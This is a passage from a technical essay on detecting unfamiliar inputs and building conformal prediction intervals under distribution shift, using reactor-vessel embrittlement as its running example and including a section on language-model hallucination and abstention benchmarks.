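However, the density does not show whether another source is more likely to have produced the input. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are proportional to p(x | foreign)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and foreign inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar density is the same at 2 and −2, but the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so the odds of being foreign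 are about 3,000 times higher at 2.

Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If a database is equally dense around fluences of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ on a log scale, it is a hundred times sparser around 10²⁰ on a linear scale.

A better generative model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the features of a network trained on ImageNet, and detection improved steadily as they worsened the fit. They also tried a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which detected nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately even though they were not in its training data.

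### Which detectors work for a predicted quantity

Softmax confidence and energy are calculated from logits for competing classes, so they can't be applied directly to an embrittlement network, which outputs a single temperature shift. An engineer could divide the possible shifts into classes of 20 °C each, but the probabilities would describe how likely each shift is, not whether the steel is unlike those in the training data. Networks that predict an error variance along with the outcome have the same limitation, because they learn the variance from the same training data.

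The Mahalanobis distance also works for regression if the analyst uses one centre for all the training data instead of one per class. Ensembles work with the standard deviation of their predictions as the score, and generative models need no change. The detectors available for the old vessel are therefore ensembles, whose members can all give the same wrong answer, and the other two methods, which measure how unusual the inputs are, much as an applicability domain does.

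### Current benchmark results

Researchers usually test detectors by mixing familiar images with images from other collections. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random foreign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports these results for a common network, ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

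| Detector | Nature photographs | Textures | Mixed objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four on textures and by far the worst on the other two collections. These foreign images are comparatively easy to detect because they look quite different from ImageNet's classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise notes that several established detectors work well only on certain kinds of image.

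How a network was trained also affects how well detectors work. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and tested them on eight foreign collections. No detector was best throughout. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76 per cent, more accurate versions tended to be better at detecting foreign inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, contrary to what many researchers had assumed, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose, though the correlation was only −0.08.

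Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending two photographs into one. These methods draw the features closer together and narrow the range of the highest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors based on the network's outputs declined more than those based on the geometry or statistics of its features. An operator who retrains a model to make it more accurate should therefore test its detector again.

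### Ambiguity is not novelty, and neither is distance

Li and colleagues think that no better formula will fix these uneven results. They argue that uncertainty about a label and distance in feature space both differ from unfamiliarity, and they tested both points in experiments.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. The networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar photographs. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate them from foreign photographs, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Foreign images of striped textures caused the opposite error, because the networks were so confident about them that detection was close to chance.

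When the threshold was set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, softmax confidence let through an average of 66.5 per cent of foreign images across 14 networks and three foreign collections. Energy and two other scores based on the logits let through more than 60 per cent. These figures include an especially hard collection of classes closely related to ImageNet's. But with softmax confidence, most networks also let through more than half of the textures and nature photographs.

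They found the same pattern in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96 per cent of the time on test data similar to its training data. At the same threshold, a detector using its confidence scores failed to flag about 95 per cent of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. This is weaker evidence than the image results, because the model's three labels also apply to the caption pairs. The model may have classified many of them correctly, in which case flagging those pairs would have been unnecessary.

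Li and colleagues tested feature distance by training a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showing it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could classify its training categories without learning what separates cats from dogs, so the features of dogs were almost identical to those of cats.

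Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant features can obscure it. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from a given foreign collection, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the combinations chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. Choosing the right combinations requires examples of the foreign inputs, which a detector's user does not have.

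### Why scale and outlier training fall short

Large networks trained on varied data learn more features, and their detection scores improve. To find out how much they can improve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, information that no real detector has. With the largest network they tested, pretrained on images from across the internet, this classifier's AUROC still fell more than 0.05 short of perfect on the hardest collection. The real detectors did not come close to that score. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but the limit applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

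Some of the benefit of scale comes from pretraining on the test images. The hardest collection consists of photographs from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and several of the best networks were pretrained on it. Their detection scores rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed. This helps if users can be sure that the pretraining data included the inputs they are worried about, but those inputs are then no longer new to the network.

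More training data can make ensembles and related methods worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods score an input by how much the predictions of plausible models differ, and with unlimited familiar data only one model remains plausible. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated its uncertainty from the range of settings that fitted the data. As they added training images, that range shrank and detection got worse. The straight lines fitted to four times as many measurements show the same effect.

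A different remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a collection of foreign examples x′:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong classification, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the second term. When Li and colleagues trained a network this way on small photographs, detection improved on most collections of unfamiliar images, but not on handwritten digits. Accuracy on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent, because the network had learned to give uncertain predictions for inputs that it could otherwise have classified.

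*AOE* (2026) shows how much the benefit of outlier exposure depends on the kind of foreign input. A network trained this way on 100 classes of small photographs reached an AUROC of 0.999 for Tiny ImageNet, 0.81 for handwritten digits and 0.77 for a closely related set of photographs. Researchers often draw their training outliers from photographs similar to those in Tiny ImageNet, which would explain the near-perfect score.

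A network trained with an extra class for "anything else" can also miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Combining confidence with feature distance helped on some datasets but not others.

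### What defenders can answer

A score can be useful without measuring novelty itself, as long as it is related to novelty in the cases that matter. An AUROC of 0.89 is far better than chance. An operator who knows which foreign inputs are likely, such as images from a faulty camera, can test a detector on them. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps, and that an extra class can work when its examples represent the inputs users will encounter.

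Diers and Pigorsch also argue that training on known outliers carries over to unknown ones. They trained a separate program to distinguish a classifier's softmax outputs on familiar images from its outputs on photographs of food. The program then detected unrelated outlier images better than earlier methods. They left the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy could not fall. Even ordinary outlier exposure barely affected the error on familiar test images in their five data sets, perhaps because their networks were pretrained. They did not report accuracy on altered images, where Li and colleagues found the large loss.

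Newer detectors use knowledge from outside the training set. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), one language model generates broad categories, and another, which can also interpret images, proposes names of foreign objects that might appear. The detector can then check whether a picture fits "airplane" better than "cat" or "dog". This answers the objection that a classifier of cats and dogs has no information about airplanes, at least for foreign objects that somebody can name.

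Li and colleagues have shown that these detectors come with no guarantee, but they may still be useful. The argument against them is strongest when an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones in ways the model had no reason to learn. A network that predicts embrittlement may not have learned to separate flux from fluence, but the engineer knows both values and can directly measure how far they are from the training data.

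### When nobody outside can inspect the training data

Someone who uses a language model as an adviser usually cannot see its training data, and often cannot see its logits or features either, so they cannot directly measure whether a question goes beyond that data. They can test whether the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, when it cannot answer reliably.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, using a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, which excludes correct answers (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

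The rate varies widely among leading models. In late October 2026, it was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra answered more questions correctly than all but one other model.

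A low rate does not make a model's answers more reliable. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 per cent. It gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 questions, so 72 per cent of its answers are right. A second model answers only 20 questions correctly but has a rate of 11 per cent. It gives wrong answers to about 9 of the other 80, so 69 per cent of its answers are right. The second model makes far fewer mistakes mainly because it answers so few questions. The lowest rate on one of Artificial Analysis' rankings, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

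Developers can also change how readily a model abstains without changing much of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent in September 2026, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The measured rate also depends on the test. OpenAI's launch page gave a rate of 4.2 per cent and later 2 per cent for the same model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). A user who wants to know how a model behaves on a particular subject, such as reactor steel, therefore needs to test it with questions on that subject.

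### When the right answer is missing from every sample

Another test is to ask a model the same question many times and examine the range of answers. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) has a model restate each question in five ways and answer each version ten times. A program groups the 50 answers by meaning and returns the largest groups, up to a cutoff. Azizi sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out cases to build sets or intervals that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate. The target rate was 90 per cent.

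No cutoff can reach that target if the right answer is often missing from all 50 samples. Azizi uses "matchability" to mean the share of questions whose right answer is among the samples. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, matchability was 37, 34 and 21 per cent for three small models, and the answer sets contained the right answer at exactly those rates. The guarantee still holds for questions whose right answer is among the samples, if the cutoff is calculated from such questions, but a user can't tell which questions those are. Over all six sets of questions, matchability rose only from 61 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters to 66 per cent for one with 32 billion.

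A simple classifier can partly predict from a question's wording whether the right answer will be among the samples. When only the questions predicted to have a right answer there were selected, the average hit rate was 74 per cent, compared with 65 per cent overall. Azizi proves that the classifier's mistakes limit the achievable hit rate. If a share ρ of the selected questions have no right answer among the samples, and the target hit rate is 1 − α, the actual rate lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With a target of 90 per cent and ρ at 20 per cent, the actual rate is between 70 and 80 per cent.

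Disagreement among the samples gives some warning that the right answer is missing, with an AUROC of 0.70. A detector trained for the purpose reached 0.78. The trained detector abstained on 46 per cent of the questions. The right answer was missing in 57 per cent of those cases, but in the other 43 per cent the detector withheld a set that contained it. A rival rule abstained on 88 per cent of the questions, and the right answer was missing in 37 per cent of those. The trained detector needed 50 generated answers for each question.

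Consulting a second model is a weaker check than it seems. Azizi's three small models, like the members of an ensemble, tend to fail on the same questions. They agreed on 81 per cent of questions in whether their samples included the right answer, compared with the 50 to 53 per cent expected if their gaps were independent.

These tests measure how a model behaves on questions with known answers, which is only indirect evidence of whether its training data support an answer. A model can fail to recall a fact that is in its training data, or work out one that is not. Average rates also do not show whether a particular answer is a guess. Nobody can score a model's answer about the old vessel, because no steel sample has spent a century at that flux. If a language model predicts a shift of about 100 °C, it may be repeating the prediction that Jacobs and colleagues published in 2023, in which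 case the agreement would not be evidence that either is right.

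## Prediction intervals under shift: conformal methods and extrapolation bounds

An engineer who sets a safety margin needs to know how large an error might be, which an OOD detector's score does not measure. Conformal prediction, the method Azizi used to choose a cutoff for sets of answers, can also produce an interval around a single number. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, and it works with any predictive model. It guarantees how often its intervals will contain the true value, a rate called coverage, but the guarantee depends on how the new case relates to the cases used to build the interval. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't settle whether anyone can trust an error bar on the old vessel's predicted shift.

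### From past errors to an interval

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The analyst fits a model f to one part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. Each calibration case gets a score, usually the size of the model's error, $s_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$. The analyst then sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest as the cutoff q, where

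$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here 1 − α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new input x runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration measurements of embrittlement and wants 90 per cent coverage, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 20 °C, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 20 °C.

The proof uses ranks. If the new steel comes from the same process as the 99 calibration steels, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the errors. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. The argument holds even for a bad model, which has larger errors and so gets a wider interval. It also holds for any sample size n, with coverage of at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n +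 1). But with fewer than nine calibration cases, k exceeds n, and the only interval that guarantees 90 per cent coverage is infinite.

The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but a vessel at 80 years and samples from younger vessels do not, because anyone could pick out the old vessel from its fluence alone.

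### An average over inputs

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all the inputs that might occur. Suppose that 90 per cent of cases have low fluence and their intervals contain the true shift 95 per cent of the time, while the intervals for the remaining, high-fluence cases contain it only 45 per cent of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45, or 90 per cent, which satisfies a 90 per cent guarantee.

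*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) points out that when the score is the plain error, the interval also has the same width everywhere. In the engineer's example, the old vessel would get 100 ± 20 °C, and a steel in the middle of the data would also get ± 20 °C, so the engineer couldn't tell from the width which prediction has less data behind it.

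Angelopoulos and Bates describe a different score that can make the width vary. It divides each error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, σ(x), so the interval becomes f(x) ± qσ(x). This helps if σ(x) is larger where the model is worse, which may not be true outside the data. In the earlier example of straight lines fitted to exposures from 0 to 10, the lines disagreed by about 2 °C at an exposure of 15, where their error was 100 °C. If calibration multiplied the disagreement by five, the interval would run from 140 to 160 °C, but the true outcome would be 250 °C.

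Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, tested prediction intervals on a curve with one input. They trained on data from a limited range and built intervals with four methods: conformal prediction applied to a neural network, a Gaussian process (which assumes a form of smoothness), a neural network with a probability distribution over its parameters, and an ensemble trained to make its members differ from one another. All four had close to their stated coverage inside the training range, but departed clearly from that coverage when the test included points outside the range.

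A guarantee of 90 per cent coverage at each input would be better. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can provide this for all possible distributions unless its intervals have infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously. This is because an exact combination of flux, fluence and chemistry hardly ever recurs, so a finite sample cannot rule out unusual behaviour at that combination. Practical methods therefore aim for a guarantee stronger than average coverage over all inputs but weaker than coverage at each one.

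### Weighting the calibration errors

An ageing fleet of reactors is a case of covariate shift, with more high-fluence vessels than the calibration data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the guarantee to such cases. Their method uses the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in calibration}}$$

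Suppose steels above a fluence of 3×10¹⁹ make up 5 per cent of the calibration data and 20 per cent of the fleet, and nothing else differs. The ratio of fleet share to calibration share is 20/5, or 4, for these steels and 80/95, or about 0.84, for the others.

The proof again asks which of the n + 1 cases is the new one, if someone has shuffled them. Without a shift, each is equally likely. With a shift, the probability of an arrangement in which case i is the new one is the product of all the calibration densities, multiplied by $w(x_i)$. The densities of the outcomes are the same in every arrangement because the relation between input and outcome has not changed. Everything except the weight cancels, so case i is the new one with probability

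$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

where x is the new input. The new case itself has w(x) in the numerator. The analyst assigns each calibration error its probability $p_i$ and assigns the new case's share to an error of infinity, since its true error is unknown. The cutoff q is the smallest error at which the accumulated probability reaches 1 − α.

With 99 calibration points of weight 1 and a new point of weight w, the k smallest calibration errors have a total probability of k/(99 + w). For a target of 90 per cent, the cutoff is the kth smallest error, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least 0.9 × (99 + w). A new point of weight 1 gives k = 90, as in the unweighted method. A weight of 6 gives k = 95, and a weight of 11 gives k = 99, the largest calibration error. Above 11, all 99 errors together have less than 90 per cent of the probability, so the interval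 becomes infinite.

For 90 per cent coverage, the interval is infinite once the new point's weight exceeds one ninth of the total weight of the calibration points. An infinite interval is a useful sign that inputs like this one are too rare in the calibration data to support any limit at the chosen coverage. The threshold rises with the amount of calibration data, and is 111 for 999 points of weight 1.

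Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, described by five inputs. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a straight-line model to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter and tested it on the rest. They created a shift by resampling the test points so that some values of two inputs became more common. Ordinary intervals, meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes, covered 90.2 per cent without the shift and 82.2 per cent with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised the coverage under the shift to 90.8 per cent.

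Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weights, because a few heavily weighted errors determined the cutoff. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is about 68 for 100 calibration steels with the weights of 4 and 0.84 above. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration points, its coverage varied about as much as the weighted method's.

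### When the density ratio does not exist

In practice, analysts have to estimate the ratio. They can do this without outcomes by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs in use. If p is the classifier's probability that an input comes from use, the estimated weight for that input is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. Weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0 per cent coverage on the wing data.

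That test was favourable to the method, because resampling can't create inputs outside the original data. The theorem requires that any region of inputs with nonzero probability in use also has nonzero probability in calibration. The old vessel fails this condition because no calibration sample can combine its flux with its fluence. The ratio therefore has a zero density in its denominator and is undefined. Treating it as infinite would give an infinite interval, which would be a reasonable warning.

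An estimated ratio usually gives no such warning. Logistic regression never outputs a probability of exactly 1, so its weights are always finite. Density estimates based on wide, smooth kernels assign some calibration density to regions with no calibration data. Random forests can output exactly 1, and did in about 2 per cent of the cases in the wing test. This caused numerical problems, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted the probabilities to the range 0.01 to 0.99, which caps every weight at 99.

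Such a cap can turn an infinite interval into a finite one. With 1,000 calibration points of weight 1, the interval is infinite only if the input's weight exceeds 111, which a cap of 99 prevents. The old vessel would get an interval based on the 990th smallest calibration error, which might look only slightly wider than usual. Engineers who use weighted intervals should therefore record how often the cap applies and flag those cases. They still need to check the inputs directly, for example by nearest-neighbour distance, because a smooth estimate of the weight can be far too low without ever reaching the cap.

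### Restricting the claim to the overlap

If the calibration data cover only some of the cases in use, one remedy is to make a claim only about those cases. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, do this with kernel mean matching, which finds weights without estimating either density. It resembles placing a small hill on every input, as in kernel density estimation, and adjusting the heights of the calibration hills until their combined landscape matches that of the inputs in use. If $x_i$ are the n calibration inputs, $z_j$ the m inputs in use, and h the function that turns an input into its hill, the method minimises

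$$\Big\|\,\frac{w_1 h(x_1)+\dots+w_n h(x_n)}{n}\;-\;\frac{a_1 h(z_1)+\dots+a_m h(z_m)}{m}\,\Big\|^2$$

In the ordinary version, every $a_j$ is 1. The weights $w_i$ must lie between 0 and a cap B and average about 1. In the selective version, the method also chooses each $a_j$ between 0 and 1, and can lower it for inputs that the calibration data cannot match. The $a_j$ must average at least a chosen fraction, so the method can't discard everything. It then drops the inputs with low $a_j$ and recomputes the weights for the rest.

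Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove a limit on how far coverage can differ from its target. The limit grows with the remaining mismatch between the two landscapes and shrinks as the effective sample size grows. Dropping unmatched inputs helps because matching them would require a few very large weights, which reduce the effective sample size. The limit is too loose to use as a guarantee in small samples. With an effective sample size of 100 and 95 per cent confidence, the sampling term alone is 0.62, so a target of 90 per cent would permit coverage below 30 per cent.

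They tested the method on five collections of molecules with yes-or-no properties, such as whether a molecule is toxic, so it returned sets of labels instead of intervals. The 15 per cent of molecules farthest from the centre of each collection formed the test set. The selective version kept half of these. The table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50 to 90 per cent:

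| Property | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Toxic to the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Inhibits HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On randomly chosen test molecules, the unweighted method missed its target by at most 3.5 points, so most of the large gaps come from the shift. For HIV, weights from a classifier made the results worse.

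The last column is not directly comparable with the others, because the selective version makes predictions only for the half of the molecules it keeps, which are presumably easier. It was still off by 21 points on molecules that enter the brain, possibly because the researchers fixed the share at half for every collection, whatever the true overlap. If an engineer submitted only vessels like the old one, a method with this setting would still keep half of them.

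The selective version also divides all the probability among the calibration points and leaves none for an infinite error, so its cutoff is always finite and the only warning comes from the selection step. The coverage claim does not extend to dropped cases, which need a separate decision. If 20 per cent of a fleet lies outside the support and the intervals for the rest have 90 per cent coverage, coverage for the whole fleet could be from 72 to 92 per cent.

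### Guarantees for a chosen family of shifts

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for one known shift, but an engineer may not know how the fleet will change. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a method that protects against many shifts at once. The analyst chooses a family of functions, and the coverage guarantee holds for every shift that multiplies the calibration density by a non-negative function in that family. If the family contains only constants, this is the ordinary guarantee. If it contains an indicator for each of several groups, such as welds, plates and forgings, the guarantee holds within each group, even if the groups overlap.

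The method replaces the single cutoff q with a cutoff g(x) that varies with the input. It fits g to the scores by quantile regression, which for 90 per cent coverage penalises a cutoff that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. At the best fit, no small change to g in the direction of any f in the family can reduce the penalty. Leaving aside scores that fall exactly on the cutoff, this implies

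$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(x_i)\big(\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le g(x_i)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)=0$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the cutoff is high enough for case i and 0 otherwise. So the share of cases covered, weighted by f, equals the target for every f. The sum includes the new case, with a trial value in place of its unknown score, and the interval consists of all the outcomes whose trial scores stay at or below the fitted cutoff. Because the fit treats the new case like all the others, the equation carries over to it on average.

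Adding groups makes the intervals' coverage less exact. If scores vary continuously, coverage in a group exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of calibration cases. With a 90 per cent target, 999 calibration cases, five groups and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, coverage in that group lies between 90 and 95 per cent. Adding irrelevant features to the family also widens the intervals.

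Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in American communities from population, income, employment, age and racial make-up. They used 650 communities for calibration and repeated the test on 200 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction met its 90 per cent coverage target overall but missed it when they gave more weight to communities with larger shares of particular racial groups. Their method met the target under all of these weightings.

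For shifts outside the guaranteed family, a more flexible version of the method estimates how much coverage will change. In the crime data, it predicted coverage below 90 per cent for communities with older residents and above 90 per cent for those with high incomes. The estimates agreed closely with actual coverage around two communities. An operator could use such estimates to find where an existing interval is too narrow and then add the relevant feature to the family.

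A second experiment used microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments, which differ slightly even when the procedure is the same. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. With the ordinary method, coverage varied widely between experiments, and the new method made it much more even. But Gibbs and colleagues divided the images from 14 experiments at random between calibration and testing, so every experiment in the test also contributed to the calibration data. The result does not show how the intervals would perform on images from a new laboratory.

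The theorem has the same limit, because multiplying a density of zero by any f still gives zero. No family of this kind therefore contains a shift to the old vessel's conditions. A suitable family could protect an operator whose fleet is moving towards higher fluences that the data already cover.

The interval also does not reliably become infinite outside the data. Suppose 99 calibration cases are evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99 on one input, the target coverage is 90 per cent and the cutoff is a straight line in that input. Solving the fitting problem shows that the interval stays finite until the new case lies beyond 5, about five times as far out as the data reach. Between 1 and 5, its width depends on the assumption that errors keep following the same line.

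### Bounds from the slopes inside the data

Pfister and Bühlmann make an assumption about the curve itself, so their method can make claims outside the support. They assume that, in every direction, the curve is never steeper or flatter outside the support than it is somewhere inside. Let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes inside. For a single input, any point $x_0$ in the support then limits the value at a point x further along:

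$$f(x_0)+m\,(x-x_0)\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; f(x_0)+M\,(x-x_0)$$

Suppose the curve has a value of 80 at the edge of the data and its slopes inside the data range from 2 to 5. Two units beyond the edge, the value must lie between 84 (80 + 2 × 2) and 90 (80 + 2 × 5). Ten units beyond the edge, the range is 100 to 130. Every point in the support gives such a pair of limits, and the method keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Inside the support these two limits are equal, so the prediction there does not change.

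The same idea works with curvature. If the slope is 4 at the edge, and has never risen and has never fallen by more than 0.5 per unit, the range is 87 to 88 two units out and 95 to 120 ten units out. The second range includes values that the slope-based limits exclude. The analyst has to choose whether to bound the slope or the curvature, and the data within the support may fit both assumptions. With several inputs, Pfister and Bühlmann's software uses only slopes, because curvature in every direction would take too long to compute.

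The analyst can turn the limits into a prediction interval by applying them to the quantiles of the outcome. An 80 per cent interval runs from the lower limit on the 10th percentile to the upper limit on the 90th. As a single prediction, the midpoint of the limits on the average has the smallest worst-case squared error. In the example, the midpoint is 87.

The gap between the limits also gives a score for the degree of extrapolation:

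$$S(x)=\frac{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{standard deviation of the residual noise}}$$

The limits of 84 and 90 are 6 apart, so S is 0.5 if the noise has a standard deviation of 12, and 2 if the standard deviation is 3. When S is above 1, uncertainty about how the curve continues may matter more than the noise. Unlike a distance from the data, S doesn't depend on inputs that have no effect on the outcome. A steel with an unusual amount of such an element could be far from all the data and still have an S near 0.

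Pfister and Bühlmann compared the score with the distance to the nearest data point in simulations with two or eight inputs, only one of which mattered. They removed a quarter of each input's range from the training data and tested equal numbers of points inside and outside the support. When they accepted points in order of distance, errors rose sharply after the first half, where the outside points began. When they accepted points in order of the score, errors rose sharply only after about three quarters, because at many outside points the limits almost met and the prediction was good. They built these curves to satisfy the assumption, so the test shows how well the method estimates the limits but not how often real curves stay within them.

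To test this on real data, they predicted the mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its size and weight. They divided each data set into eight slices by crown area or shell length, and predicted each slice from the other seven. Standard 80 per cent intervals, including those calibrated by conformal prediction, covered too few of the true values on some slices. Adding the extrapolation limits prevented this, but the resulting intervals were sometimes wider than necessary. Coverage of the standard intervals differed from 80 per cent mainly where the extrapolation score was high, so the score also helped flag where those intervals were unreliable.

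These results are encouraging, but six of the eight slices in each data set had data on both sides. Only the two end slices resemble the old vessel, which lies beyond the last measurement. Pfister and Bühlmann call the condition "uncheckable", since testing it would require data from outside the support.

### Slopes compared with an ageing law

An ageing law such as the Arrhenius law also restricts how a curve continues, but it can allow slopes much steeper than any in the data. Suppose the cable insulation with a life of 200 days at 110 °C had been tested at temperatures down to 90 °C. With the same activation energy, it would last about 760 days at 90 °C, and its life would increase there by about 54 days per degree of cooling. If that is the steepest slope in the data, extending it to 50 °C gives a limit of 760 + 40 × 54, or about 2,900 days, while the Arrhenius law predicts 18,000 days.

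If the analyst instead plots the logarithm of the life against the reciprocal of the absolute temperature, the law is a straight line, so every slope is the same and the limits meet at 18,000 days. The slope assumption therefore depends on the scale, and analysts often use physical knowledge to choose the scale.

Another advantage of a law based on a mechanism is that engineers can test the mechanism separately. They can measure whether oxygen reaches the middle of a sample, or whether a plastic's crystals melt below the test temperature. No comparable experiment exists for a general statement about slopes. But an analyst can calculate slope limits for any outcome, even one with no known law, and the limits widen with distance wherever the slopes in the data vary.

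Both approaches fail if a new process starts just beyond the data. In the example with exposures from 0 to 10, every slope inside the data is 10 °C per unit. Apart from noise, the upper and lower slope limits at an exposure of 15 would therefore both be 150 °C, and the extrapolation score would be near 0, but the true value is 250 °C. Tests on a plastic pipe that all end before the knee would lead to the same mistake.

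For the old vessel, the limits could start from surveillance samples at the same flux with fluences near 4×10¹⁹. The slopes could also come from test-reactor samples at higher fluences. The limits would then be right only if embrittlement at low flux never grows faster with fluence than the fastest growth found in the data. A slow process that had no time to act in the test reactors could break that condition.

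### When the relation itself changes

None of these methods can handle concept shift. Weighted conformal prediction, kernel mean matching and the guarantees of Gibbs and colleagues all assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in calibration and in use. The slope limits assume that one curve describes both the old cases and the new one.

Suppose that the steel in the earlier example, a batch of vessels that matches older ones on all nine inputs but had a different heat treatment, embrittles on average by 30 °C more than the model predicts. Every density ratio is 1, so weighting leaves the interval unchanged. The vessels lie inside the support, so the slope limits don't widen it either. If the model's errors on ordinary steel follow a normal distribution and 90 per cent are within 20 °C, the interval of ± 20 °C would contain the true shift for only about 21 per cent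 of the new batch.

Only measured outcomes from the new batch can reveal the problem. Methods that update intervals over time need these outcomes regularly, but capsule tests of a reactor vessel may be decades apart.

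## Testing the flag before relying on it

Engineers can't wait decades for capsule results, so they can test the flag on measurements they already have. They hide some of these, train the model on the rest, and check whether the flag picks out the hidden cases that the model gets wrong.

### Setting up the test

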